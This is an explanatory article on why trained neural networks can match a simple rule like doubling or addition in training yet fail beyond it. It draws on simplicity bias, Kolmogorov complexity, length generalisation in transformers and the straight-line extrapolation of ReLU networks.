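# Neural networks that match a simple rule in training and fail beyond it

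## Rules, functions and the mechanisms that compute them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the correct ones. The examples often follow a simple rule, such as addition or sorting, and the trained network may match that rule on nearly every input its makers try. Some of these networks still fail on longer sequences, larger numbers or rare cases, because their method works only on the kind of input common in training.

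Three short programs show how this can happen. Each takes a whole number n, zero or above, and should double it. The first computes 2n. The second looks n up in a table of the right answers for 0 to 99, and returns 0 for anything else. The third returns the remainder when 2n is divided by 200, written 2n mod 200.

| Program | n = 7 | n = 99 | n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 14 | 198 | 300 |
| Table for 0 to 99, otherwise 0 | 14 | 198 | 0 |
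| 2n mod 200 | 14 | 198 | 100 |

The programs give the same answers for every n from 0 to 99. Most people would expect the table to fail beyond that range, since it is long and contains nothing about the numbers it leaves out. The third program is almost as short as the correct one and performs the same multiplication, but it is wrong for every n from 100 upwards, so a short program that fits the examples can still be wrong.

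The *target rule* is the function the network should learn, defined on all inputs, including those outside training. In this example, it is doubling. The function on the training inputs is the list of pairs from 0 → 0 to 99 → 198, which all three programs share. Each program computes a different *extension* of that list, meaning a way of continuing it to every other input. The *mechanism* is the computation that turns an input into an output. Programs that agree on every input can still have different mechanisms, as n + n and 2 × n do. A *heuristic* is a mechanism, or part of one, that gives right answers on the inputs common in training without computing the target rule in general. The table and the remainder program are both heuristics for doubling.

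*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) describes agreement on every input in a set as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one on a finite set. This matters little for hand-written programs, because people can read the code. For a trained network, we have a large set of weights and a record of correct answers, so it is unclear what matching a simple rule in training implies about the network's answers on other inputs.

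### In and out of distribution

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that training inputs are drawn from. For the doubling programs, it might give each number from 0 to 99 the same chance. Inputs drawn from that distribution are *in distribution*, even if the network was not trained on them. Inputs that the distribution never or almost never produces are *out of distribution*. If 150 turns up once in a million draws, for example, a test of 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including it.

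Researchers normally test a trained network on examples held back from training, which detects a network that has only stored its training examples. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts a well-known case in which a small network learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113, from perhaps 30% of the possible pairs. At first it got the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the held-out pairs. Much later in training it became nearly perfect on the held-out pairs too, and its weights then implemented a method based on trigonometry. Stored answers and the trigonometric method fitted the training pairs equally well, so only the held-out pairs could distinguish them. But held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they cannot reveal a mechanism that is correct across that distribution and wrong beyond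 it. The remainder program, for example, would pass any number of tests on 0 to 99.

The most common way to test a network beyond its training distribution is to use longer sequences. *Length generalisation* means staying correct on sequences longer than any in the training data. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical protocol. It trains networks on problems of length under 20, such as adding two binary numbers of up to 19 digits, and tests them on lengths from 20 to 60. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is correct.

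Networks can fail on inputs only slightly different from those they trained on. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites experiments by Lee and colleagues in which small networks trained on additions of up to seven digits failed at eight. Others, trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers, failed at two. The second result is more surprising because two-digit sums are easier than the three-digit sums those networks had practised, but they were missing from the training data. The same review lists networks that do extrapolate, including one that copies strings twenty times longer than those it trained on, so failure outside the training distribution is common but not inevitable.

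### Description length

People who expect a network to find the rule often appeal to simplicity, which is usually measured by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down in a chosen language. In Python, the correct doubling program, `2*n`, takes three characters, and the remainder program, `2*n%200`, takes seven. The full table takes about 350, but the function it computes on all inputs can be written in eleven, as `2*n*(n<100)` (Python treats a true condition as 1 and a false one as 0). A mechanism with a long description can therefore compute a simple function. *Function-level simplicity* means that the input-output function has a short description, whatever mechanism computes it.

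A function's description length also depends on which inputs are included. The three programs compute the same function on the training inputs, so its description length cannot be used to choose between them. They compute different functions, with different description lengths, when all inputs are included.

The theoretical version of the idea is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. A string from ten thousand coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the string. The definition also applies to functions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, writes K(f) for the length of the shortest program that computes a function f on every finite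 input string. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice researchers use the size of the output from a compression program such as gzip instead.

The measure depends on the programming language, though only up to a point. Suppose the shortest Java program for some object has length L. A LISP programmer can take a Java compiler written in LISP, attach that program, and produce the same object with a total length of L plus the size of the compiler. The same works in reverse. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the two languages and not on the object:

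|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

The constant hardly matters for very large objects, but for small ones it can determine which counts as simpler. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a statement giving the exact complexity of one object means little. `2*n` and `2*n%200` differ by four characters, or 32 bits, which is far less than the size of any ordinary compiler. In a language whose numbers wrap round to 0 after 199, `2*n` would mean 2n mod 200, and true doubling would need the extra code. Real computers can behave in a similar way. One that stores whole numbers in eight bits wraps round at 256, so doubling 150 on it gives 44.

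*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a programming language in which a very short program prints any chosen random-looking string, by reserving that program for the purpose. Musat notes that, as a result, one can choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity when learning from finite data. Anyone who argues that a network will find "the simple rule" must therefore explain why the network's measure of simplicity resembles ours.

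### Transformers and recurrent networks

How simple a function is for a network must depend partly on how the network is built. Most research on these failures concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation.

A transformer works on *tokens*, which may be digits, letters or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token, and adds a second vector, the *positional encoding*, which depends on the token's place in the sequence. Without the positional encoding, the network would have no information about order. Phuong and Hutter (2022) point out in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that a learned table of positions has a fixed size, which limits the length of the input. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves instead,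 partly because these might let the network handle sequences longer than those in training.

The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, six in the original encoder. Each layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, moves information between positions. For a given position it computes a score sⱼ for every position j that it may draw on, and turns the scores into weights with a function called the softmax:

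wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention applies a learned transformation to the vectors at those positions, then takes their average using these weights. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The second part of the layer is the *position-wise network*, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes the vector at each position separately and in the same way. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the network converts the vectors into probabilities for the possible outputs.

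Attention takes a weighted average over the input's tokens, so the length of the input affects it directly. Suppose a head has to pick out one token among n, and gives that token a score of 5 and every other token 0. The token's weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), which is 94% with 10 tokens and 13% with 1,000. The other tokens now get most of the weight, although the network's parameters haven't changed. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem in its theoretical model by multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the input length.

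*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that for a rule without exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that the network has learned something else. This is true of the function the network computes, because one wrong answer makes it a different function, but it is too strong a claim about the mechanism. An attention head can apply the right criterion for finding a token and still fail to single it out among a thousand others. Its fault is different from that of a lookup table whose entries stop at 99, and it needs a different repair.

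A *recurrent network* reads its input one token at a time and updates an internal state h with the same function at each step, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current token. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, needs only one bit of state, which flips at each 1. If the network computes this step exactly, its answer is correct for strings of any length. However, it is slow on long inputs because n tokens take n sequential steps. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so the number of sequential steps does not grow with input length. To solve a step-by-step task in a single pass, a transformer therefore needs a *shortcut*, a shallow parallel computation that replaces the chain of steps. Shortcuts can be exact, but the ones learned in training often give wrong answers on some inputs.

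*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent networks and transformers on tasks of this kind. The recurrent networks used what they learned at one length to improve at others. The transformers shared little or nothing between lengths, and seem to have learned a separate solution for each. But the recurrent networks also failed on longer sequences when they had to write out all the intermediate results after reading the whole input.

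### Same answers, different mechanisms

To find out which mechanism a network uses, one has to change parts of it. Changing the entry for 7 in the doubling table affects only the answer for 7, while changing the 2 in 2n affects every answer except the one for 0. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) measures this difference for addition modulo p. A table and a shared rule can give identical probabilities for every possible input, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. But the table allows p²(p − 1) independent small changes to its predictions, and the shared rule allows only p − 1. For p = 7, these counts are 294 and 6. Lžičař acknowledges that the count depends on which parts of the network the investigator allows to vary. An ordinary trained network scored 294 at p = 7, but so did the same kind of network before any training, so one cannot tell from the count what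 a network has learned.

A more common intervention is *ablation*, which removes or neutralises part of a network to see whether its answers depend on that part. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used a related method. They ran a network on two inputs, copied the activity of a few components from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer switched to match. The smallest set of components that reliably switches the answer is a measure of the circuit that carries it. All 30 of the recurrent networks they trained on parity reached 100% accuracy, but the circuit had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models that differ only in their *seed*, the random number that fixes a network's initial weights, can also have circuits of different sizes. On a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, the circuit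 had two attention heads in some models and three in others. The exact sizes depend on how reliable the switch is required to be, and circuits of different sizes may still give the same answer on every input.

Models that perform equally well in training sometimes differ beyond it. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) reports on four transformers that all scored 100% at the training lengths, up to 12. Three fell almost to chance by length 50, while the largest, with about 166,000 weights, was still perfect at length 1,000. Greater size does not guarantee success on longer inputs, however. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones, although training on 30 digits did carry over to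 60.

Yang and colleagues studied how long training strings must be to guarantee that a learner finds the target rule. Their ideal learner sees every string up to some length, fits all of them perfectly, and knows a limit on the size of the program for the rule. The program is written in a variant of RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. They proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from that limit, even for transformers with two layers. This result applies when numerical precision inside attention can grow with the length of the input. If precision is fixed throughout the transformer, as it is on real hardware, an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, but in the worst case that length grows exponentially with the size of the program.

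## What a preference for simple functions settles and what it leaves open

Yang and colleagues derived exponential training lengths for the worst case, in which the target rule may be any program up to a given size. Networks may need much shorter training lengths if they tend to compute simple functions and the target rule is simple too. Researchers have good evidence of this tendency, mostly from networks so small that one can count every function they might compute.

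### Random networks and simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied untrained networks with random weights. Their network takes seven bits as input, passes them through two layers of 40 ReLU units, and returns one bit. A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns one bit to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

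Some functions appeared very often in the ten billion draws, and all the frequent ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never repeat one. Simple here means having low *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a measure related to file compression. To calculate it, one writes the function's 128 answers in a row and counts, roughly, how many new patterns appear from left to right. A row of 128 zeros contains hardly any. Other measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

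An inequality from algorithmic information theory, which Dingle and colleagues published in 2018, limits how probable a complex function can be:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity, calculated here over all 128 inputs. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the limit on P(f).

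The inequality holds because a probable function always has a short description. Anyone who knows the network's design can work out the probabilities and give the shortest codes to the most probable functions, much as Morse code does with common letters. A function with probability 1/1,000 needs a code of about 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the design. A function with no description that short must be less probable. This implies that any function a network strongly favours is simple, but it doesn't prove that a given network favours some functions over others.

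Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They extrapolated this figure from a curve that fits the more frequent functions, because a sample of ten billion draws is too small to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

### How strong the bias has to be

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias helps trained networks. They kept the seven-bit inputs but mainly used tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of ReLU, because the bias in tanh networks weakens as the initial random weights get larger. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64.

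Training fixes 64 answers and leaves 64 free, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training data perfectly. Choosing among them at random gives chance performance on the test inputs. When the target was simple, networks with a strong bias toward simple functions did far better than chance and significantly better than networks with a weaker bias. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly.

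Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was still too weak, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. A random network will then usually compute a complex function, even though any given simple function is more probable than any given complex one.

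By contrast, the function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Since it fitted all 64 training inputs, it must have been wrong on some of the others.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs. Larger initial weights made the random functions more complex and the trained networks less accurate. These networks can compute too many functions to count, so the evidence is less direct.

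The argument also requires training to preserve the bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces each function that fits the data about as often as random weights would. Mingard and colleagues found this to be roughly true for their seven-bit networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined image classifiers whose weights take only two values. Gradient descent tended to give better test accuracy than randomly chosen weights that fit the same training images, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. So with little data, gradient descent seems to add a substantial bias of its own.

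A bias towards simplicity can also reduce accuracy within the training distribution. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for replacements for the ReLU activation function that would improve test accuracy on particular datasets. For image classification, they gained very little, and a search that started from ReLU ended at a smoother version of it. For tables of mixed data, where changing the day of the week can abruptly change the answer, the replacements let neural networks match the accuracy of decision trees. On many of these tables, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions.

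### Counting the extensions

None of this evidence concerns inputs outside the training distribution. The seven-bit network cannot take an eight-bit string as input. For images, Mingard and colleagues define a function only by its outputs on the training and test images, and both sets come from the same distribution.

The same limit applies to a guarantee that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculate from the bias. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If training selects among the fitting functions in proportion to their probabilities, then with confidence 1 − δ the expected error rate ε obeys

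−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

With 10,000 examples, P(U) = 2^(−50) and δ = 0.05, the error rate ε on fresh inputs from the training distribution is at most about 0.5%. The formula does not limit the error rate on inputs from outside that distribution.

Suppose a network accepts strings of any length and gives the right answer for all 128 seven-bit strings, which are its training inputs. There are 256 eight-bit strings, and the answer to each could be 0 or 1. The function on the training inputs can therefore be extended to eight-bit strings in 2²⁵⁶ ways, or about 10⁷⁷. With k possible answers and M new inputs, there are k^M extensions.

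As with the doubling programs, the function's simplicity on the training inputs gives no reason to expect one extension over another, but its simplicity on all inputs can give one. Listing 256 new answers that look like coin tosses takes about 256 extra bits, while a short rule that produces the answers for both lengths takes few extra bits or none. A bias towards functions that are simple on all inputs can therefore make each patternless extension extremely improbable. But there are a great many patternless extensions, so the strength of the bias matters, as it did for Mingard and colleagues. If the bias is strong enough, the network will probably follow some short rule on the new inputs.

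That short rule may still be the wrong one. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year that is not divisible by 400. Suppose a network trains on the years 1901 to 2099. Divisibility by 4 gives the right answer for all of them, because the only century year in the range, 2000, is a leap year, but it fails for 1900 and 2100.

Divisibility by 4 is also shorter than the full rule in any ordinary programming language, since the full rule adds two more tests to it. A learner that always selects the shortest function that fits the training data will therefore choose it, and no test on years inside the range can reveal the mistake. The same learner would get doubling right, because `2*n` is shorter than its rivals. So a learner that prefers functions that are simple on all inputs can choose between extensions, but whether it chooses correctly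 depends on the target rule and on which inputs the training data covers.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If engineers have struggled with a problem for decades, a trivial solution that passes held-out tests probably relies on superficial features of the training data. This advice fits object recognition better than arithmetic, where the correct rule is often short.

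### A guarantee when the true rule is simplest

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for simplicity outside the training distribution. Ge and colleagues began with an image generator and pictures of circles in eight combinations of background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small). They trained the generator on one combination and the three that differ from it in a single attribute, with 50,000 images of each. The generator then produced accurate images of the other four.

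Ge and colleagues used an easier task to compare networks that succeed beyond their training data with networks that fail there. A small network had to copy three numbers from input to output. The training inputs lay close to four corners of a cube, (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), and the trained network also copied correctly near the other four. They then trained more networks to copy near the original corners but give altered outputs near the rest. They measured complexity by adding up the squares of all the weights and biases. The total was consistently higher for the networks with altered outputs, although all the networks copied correctly near the original corners.

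Their theory generalises from this example. Write R(β) for the complexity of a model with weights β, such as that sum of squares. Many choices of β may predict equally well on the training distribution. Ge and colleagues assume that one of them, β*, also gives the right predictions on the new distribution, and that β* has the lowest R of them all. They study a learner that minimises

ℓₙ(β) + λR(β)

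where ℓₙ(β) is the average loss on n training examples and λ sets the size of the penalty for complexity.

In the *constant-gap* case, every other β that fits the training distribution is more complex than β* by at least a fixed amount Δ. Ge and colleagues prove that the learner's excess loss on the new distribution falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Part of their bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that part.

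In the *vanishing-gap* case, a rival can be almost as simple as β* only if its weights are almost the same. If a rival's complexity exceeds that of β* by a small amount d, its distance from β* must be at most d^τ, where τ is at least 9. With d = 0.5, the distance is at most about 0.002. Under this condition, the excess loss falls as n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)), again apart from logarithmic factors. For τ = 9 this is roughly n^(−0.93), so the learner needs only somewhat more data than in the constant-gap case.

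These results also assume that the correct answer for a given input is the same in both distributions and that the learner actually finds the minimum. Ordinary networks violate both gap conditions as stated, because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, gives different weights but the same function and the same sum of squares. Ge and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which reversing the sign of every weight leaves both unchanged. They expect the theorems to hold if one treats equivalent weights as a single model, but they leave the proof to future work.

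The assumption that β* is the simplest model that fits is the more serious restriction. It is plausible for copying, because the output equals the input, while each altered network had to produce arbitrary outputs in four extra places. It fails for leap years under any measure that ranks divisibility by 4 as simpler than the full rule. The learner would still converge on the simplest model that fits, so more data from 1901 to 2099 would bring it closer to the wrong rule. The choice of measure also matters, because the sum of squared weights may not necessarily rank functions in the same order as program length or, for transformers, length in RASP.

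### How the amount of data changes the preferred model

Ge and colleagues compare models that fit the training distribution equally well. With limited data, a learner may prefer a simpler model that fits less well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this trade-off by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the correct answers for N inputs that they already have. You could first send a model, which costs L bits, and then the information needed to recover the answers from its predictions. Let D be the average number of extra bits per example that this takes, compared with the best possible predictions. The part of the total cost that depends on the model is then

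L + N × D

A learner that minimises this cost uses a crude model when data is scarce, and a more accurate one when there is enough data to justify its length. Suppose it has a choice of three models:

| Model | Description cost (bits) | Excess data cost (bits per example) | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 0.2 | 300 | 2,100 | 20,100 |
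| Intermediate | 500 | 0.05 | 550 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Detailed | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The crude and intermediate models have equal totals when 100 + 0.2N = 500 + 0.05N, or at N ≈ 2,700 examples. The intermediate and detailed models have equal totals at N = 30,000. The learner therefore uses the crude model up to about 2,700 examples, the intermediate one from there to 30,000, and the detailed one after that.

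Any of these models could be the best outside the training distribution. Suppose the task is to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. The crude model might rely only on whether the background contains water, and the intermediate model on the bird itself. The detailed model might also use clues to where each photograph was taken, which improve its predictions for those places but worsen them for new ones. More data would then make the learner more reliable in new places at first, but less reliable after 30,000 examples.

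Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image was more accurate, but using it meant learning many separate patterns. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another, they switched from shape to watermarks as the data increased. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because the theory covers only models that use one clue at a time, while a network can combine them.

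The researchers estimated L by training networks on each clue separately and adding up the extra prediction errors the networks made before learning it. By this definition, a model is simple if a network learns it from few examples. This avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language, but it requires training networks on each clue before the theory can predict when a network will switch clues. The theory also doesn't explain why one clue is easier for the network than another.

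The same formula applies to heuristics. If a heuristic and the target rule give the same answers on the whole training distribution, the data take the same number of bits to encode with either one, and the learner chooses the one with the shorter description however much data it has. If they disagree on rare inputs, enough data can change the choice. Suppose the target rule takes 100 more bits to describe than the heuristic, the two disagree once in a million examples, and each of the heuristic's errors adds 10 bits to the encoded data. The heuristic then adds an average of 0.00001 bits per example, and the target rule gives a shorter total only after ten million examples.

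### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that appeals to simple models rely on a theorem about whole classes of models, not individual ones. The theorem, from classical learning theory, concerns a class's *capacity*, which measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there is enough training data, every model in the class will probably have a similar error rate on the training examples and on fresh examples from the same distribution.

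A small class of models has low capacity and gets the same guarantee, even if each model in it is very complicated. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity. For any number of points, one can choose their positions so that each possible labelling has a value of α that fits it.

Large neural networks fall outside the classical guarantee because they have enough capacity to fit random labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017. Many researchers therefore explain the networks' success by a bias towards simple individual models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. They doubt that anyone will find a robust one, because the length of a model's description depends on the language used to describe it.

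Some bounds apply to individual models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these are tight only if the models that fit the data are also simple by the chosen standard. Similarly, the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use allows a large error rate when P(U), the probability that random weights fit the training data, is tiny. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well the task suits the network.

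The theorems of Ge and colleagues do connect an individual model's simplicity to generalisation, but they assume that the true model is the simplest one that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues want a justification for this kind of assumption. One they discuss is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. They also consider making the assumption only for particular domains. This seems the most promising approach for algorithmic tasks, since we know the target rule and can compare its length with that of its rivals. But even a general theorem for individual models would not be enough if, like the classical one, it covered only fresh inputs from the training distribution.

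### Simple programs or simple functions

Researchers also disagree about whether training favours simple functions or simple programs. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman proposes that training searches for simple programs, meaning computations built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. Furman compares a network's design to a chip that engineers can configure into many different circuits. Every configuration has the same number of settings, but some circuits are much simpler than others.

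The essay treats *Solomonoff induction* as its ideal, a method of prediction that no computer can carry out. The method considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In this setting, having a simple function is equivalent to having a short program, because the method always includes the shortest program for each function.

Furman argues that real training starts from one particular set of weights and changes them a little at a time. The network may be running a much longer program than the shortest one for its function, and the existence of the short program doesn't help gradient descent find it. Two networks that compute the same function on all inputs, such as one that uses the table for modular addition and one that uses the shared rule, can therefore change differently under further training.

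One reader replied that the claim that networks tend to generalise well is ultimately about the function they learn. Furman agreed, but added that generalisation is not a property of the function by itself. Pakman and colleagues similarly note that solutions that generalise well cannot be identified from the training set alone, because how well they generalise depends on the test inputs.

These positions are compatible. Two networks that agree on all inputs make the same errors on every test, so a difference in mechanism cannot make one of them generalise better. But nobody can observe a network's answers to all inputs, and the mechanism is useful evidence because it determines the answers we haven't seen. For example, correct answers for every year from 1901 to 2099 don't show how a network will classify 2100, but if we establish that it only checks divisibility by 4, we know before running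 it that it will wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year.

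## Curves that networks continue as straight lines

The output of a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line as its input grows, however the network is trained. If the target rule is a curve such as x², the network will therefore be wrong for large inputs, no matter how closely it fits the curve in training.

### Where the straight line comes from

A ReLU unit with a single input x computes max(0, wx + b), where training sets the numbers w and b. Its graph is flat on one side of x = −b/w and slopes on the other. A network with one hidden layer multiplies the outputs of many such units by further weights and adds them up. The resulting graph consists of straight pieces and can bend only where one of the units does, so ten units allow at most ten bends. After the last bend, the graph continues as a straight line.

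Extra layers allow many more bends, but still a finite number. With several inputs, the pieces become regions, and within each region the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Multiplying all the inputs by a growing number t moves them along a ray from the origin. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the network applies the same constant and weights everywhere on the ray beyond some value of t.

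Four units are enough to fit x² roughly between 0 and 4. Writing R for ReLU, the network is

f(x) = R(x) + 2R(x − 1) + 2R(x − 2) + 2R(x − 3)

The network's output is flat below 0, and its other pieces have slopes 1, 3, 5 and 7. It equals x² at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and differs from it by at most 0.25 between those points. The last piece, 7x − 12, continues as a straight line beyond x = 4. At x = 10 it gives 58, while x² is 100, and at x = 100 it gives 688, while x² is 10,000.

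Shorter pieces improve the fit. If every piece has width h, the largest error between 0 and 4 is h²/4, and the last piece has slope 8 − h.

| Width of each piece | Largest error from 0 to 4 | Output at x = 10 (rule: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 63.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 63.94 |

The error inside the training range can become as small as we like, but the output at 10 never reaches 64, the value at 10 of the tangent to the curve at 4. This tangent is the line 8x − 16, which falls short of x² by (x − 4)².

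Trained networks behave similarly. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of 64 ReLU units on x² from −3 to 3. Beyond 3, its output roughly followed 6x − 9, the tangent to x² at x = 3. They also trained smaller networks, with at most 12 bends, on 5 to 150 points. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly improved the placement of the bends inside the range. Training does not favor adding a bend at 5, because it would not reduce the error on data from −3 to 3.

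### How soon the network straightens

A network with a finite number of bends must eventually become straight, but one that fits x² up to 4 could still have another bend at 6 or 600. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what gradient descent produces just outside the training range.

Their main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an idealisation in which the layer is infinitely wide and each training step is infinitesimally small. Take any direction v and measure the slope of the network's output between distances t and t + h:

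(f((t + h)v) − f(tv)) / h → βᵥ as t → ∞

The slope approaches a constant βᵥ, which depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of βᵥ at a distance proportional to 1/ε, so dividing ε by ten requires at most about ten times the distance.

Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary networks, with two or four layers, on quadratic functions and on sums of cosines, square roots or absolute values. Training inputs lay within 0.5 or 1 of zero in each dimension, and test inputs ranged up to 2, 5 or 10. To check for straightness, they followed the outputs along thousands of random directions, starting at the edge of the training data and continuing outward for about ten times its range. In more than 96% of cases, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation in the output. At least on these tasks, the networks' outputs therefore became nearly straight almost immediately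 outside the training range.

The networks failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The researchers measured error as a percentage of the right answer, so a network that continued x² along its tangent at x = 1 would have an error of 81% at x = 10, where it would output 19 instead of 100. With suitable settings, the networks did extrapolate sums of absolute values, since |x| consists of two straight pieces.

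Rocha and colleagues argue that a ReLU network can extrapolate a rule exactly if the rule consists of straight pieces and all its corners lie inside the training range. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-toothed sawtooth would miss the other 47. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee success. Some of the networks that Xu and colleagues trained on |x| went wrong outside the training range, even though the corner at zero was inside it.

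For linear rules, Xu and colleagues proved a stronger result, again in the idealised regime. As the number of examples grows, the network converges to the rule on all inputs if the training distribution covers a connected region that meets every ray from the origin. Coverage matters because a ReLU network can treat opposite directions differently. For example, the function 2R(x) equals 2x for positive x but 0 for negative x, so a network trained to double numbers from 0 to 99 might double 150 correctly but not −5. In experiments with up to 32 inputs, errors were small when the data covered all directions and much larger when the researchers fixed one input at 0.1 or kept some inputs positive.

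A network can also extrapolate a nonlinear rule if its designers know which nonlinear operation the task needs and build it in. A standard algorithm for finding the shortest route to each point on a map repeatedly adds the length of a road to the distance already found, then takes the minimum over all the roads that lead to that point. Taking the minimum is the nonlinear step. Xu and colleagues built it into a network and trained the network on maps with 20 to 40 points. On maps with 50 to 70 points, it did better than a network that summed over the roads.

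### Other activation functions

*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that networks of any depth with tanh activations approach a constant along every ray, because tanh levels off at both ends.

Rocha and colleagues found the same levelling off with sigmoid units, which are also S-shaped. Their network, trained on x² from −3 to 3, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and slopes on the other, but the network's output grew on both sides because some of its units sloped to the left and others to the right. At x = 200 its output was about 1,100, while x² is 40,000. Fourteen of fifteen GELU networks of various sizes grew on both sides.

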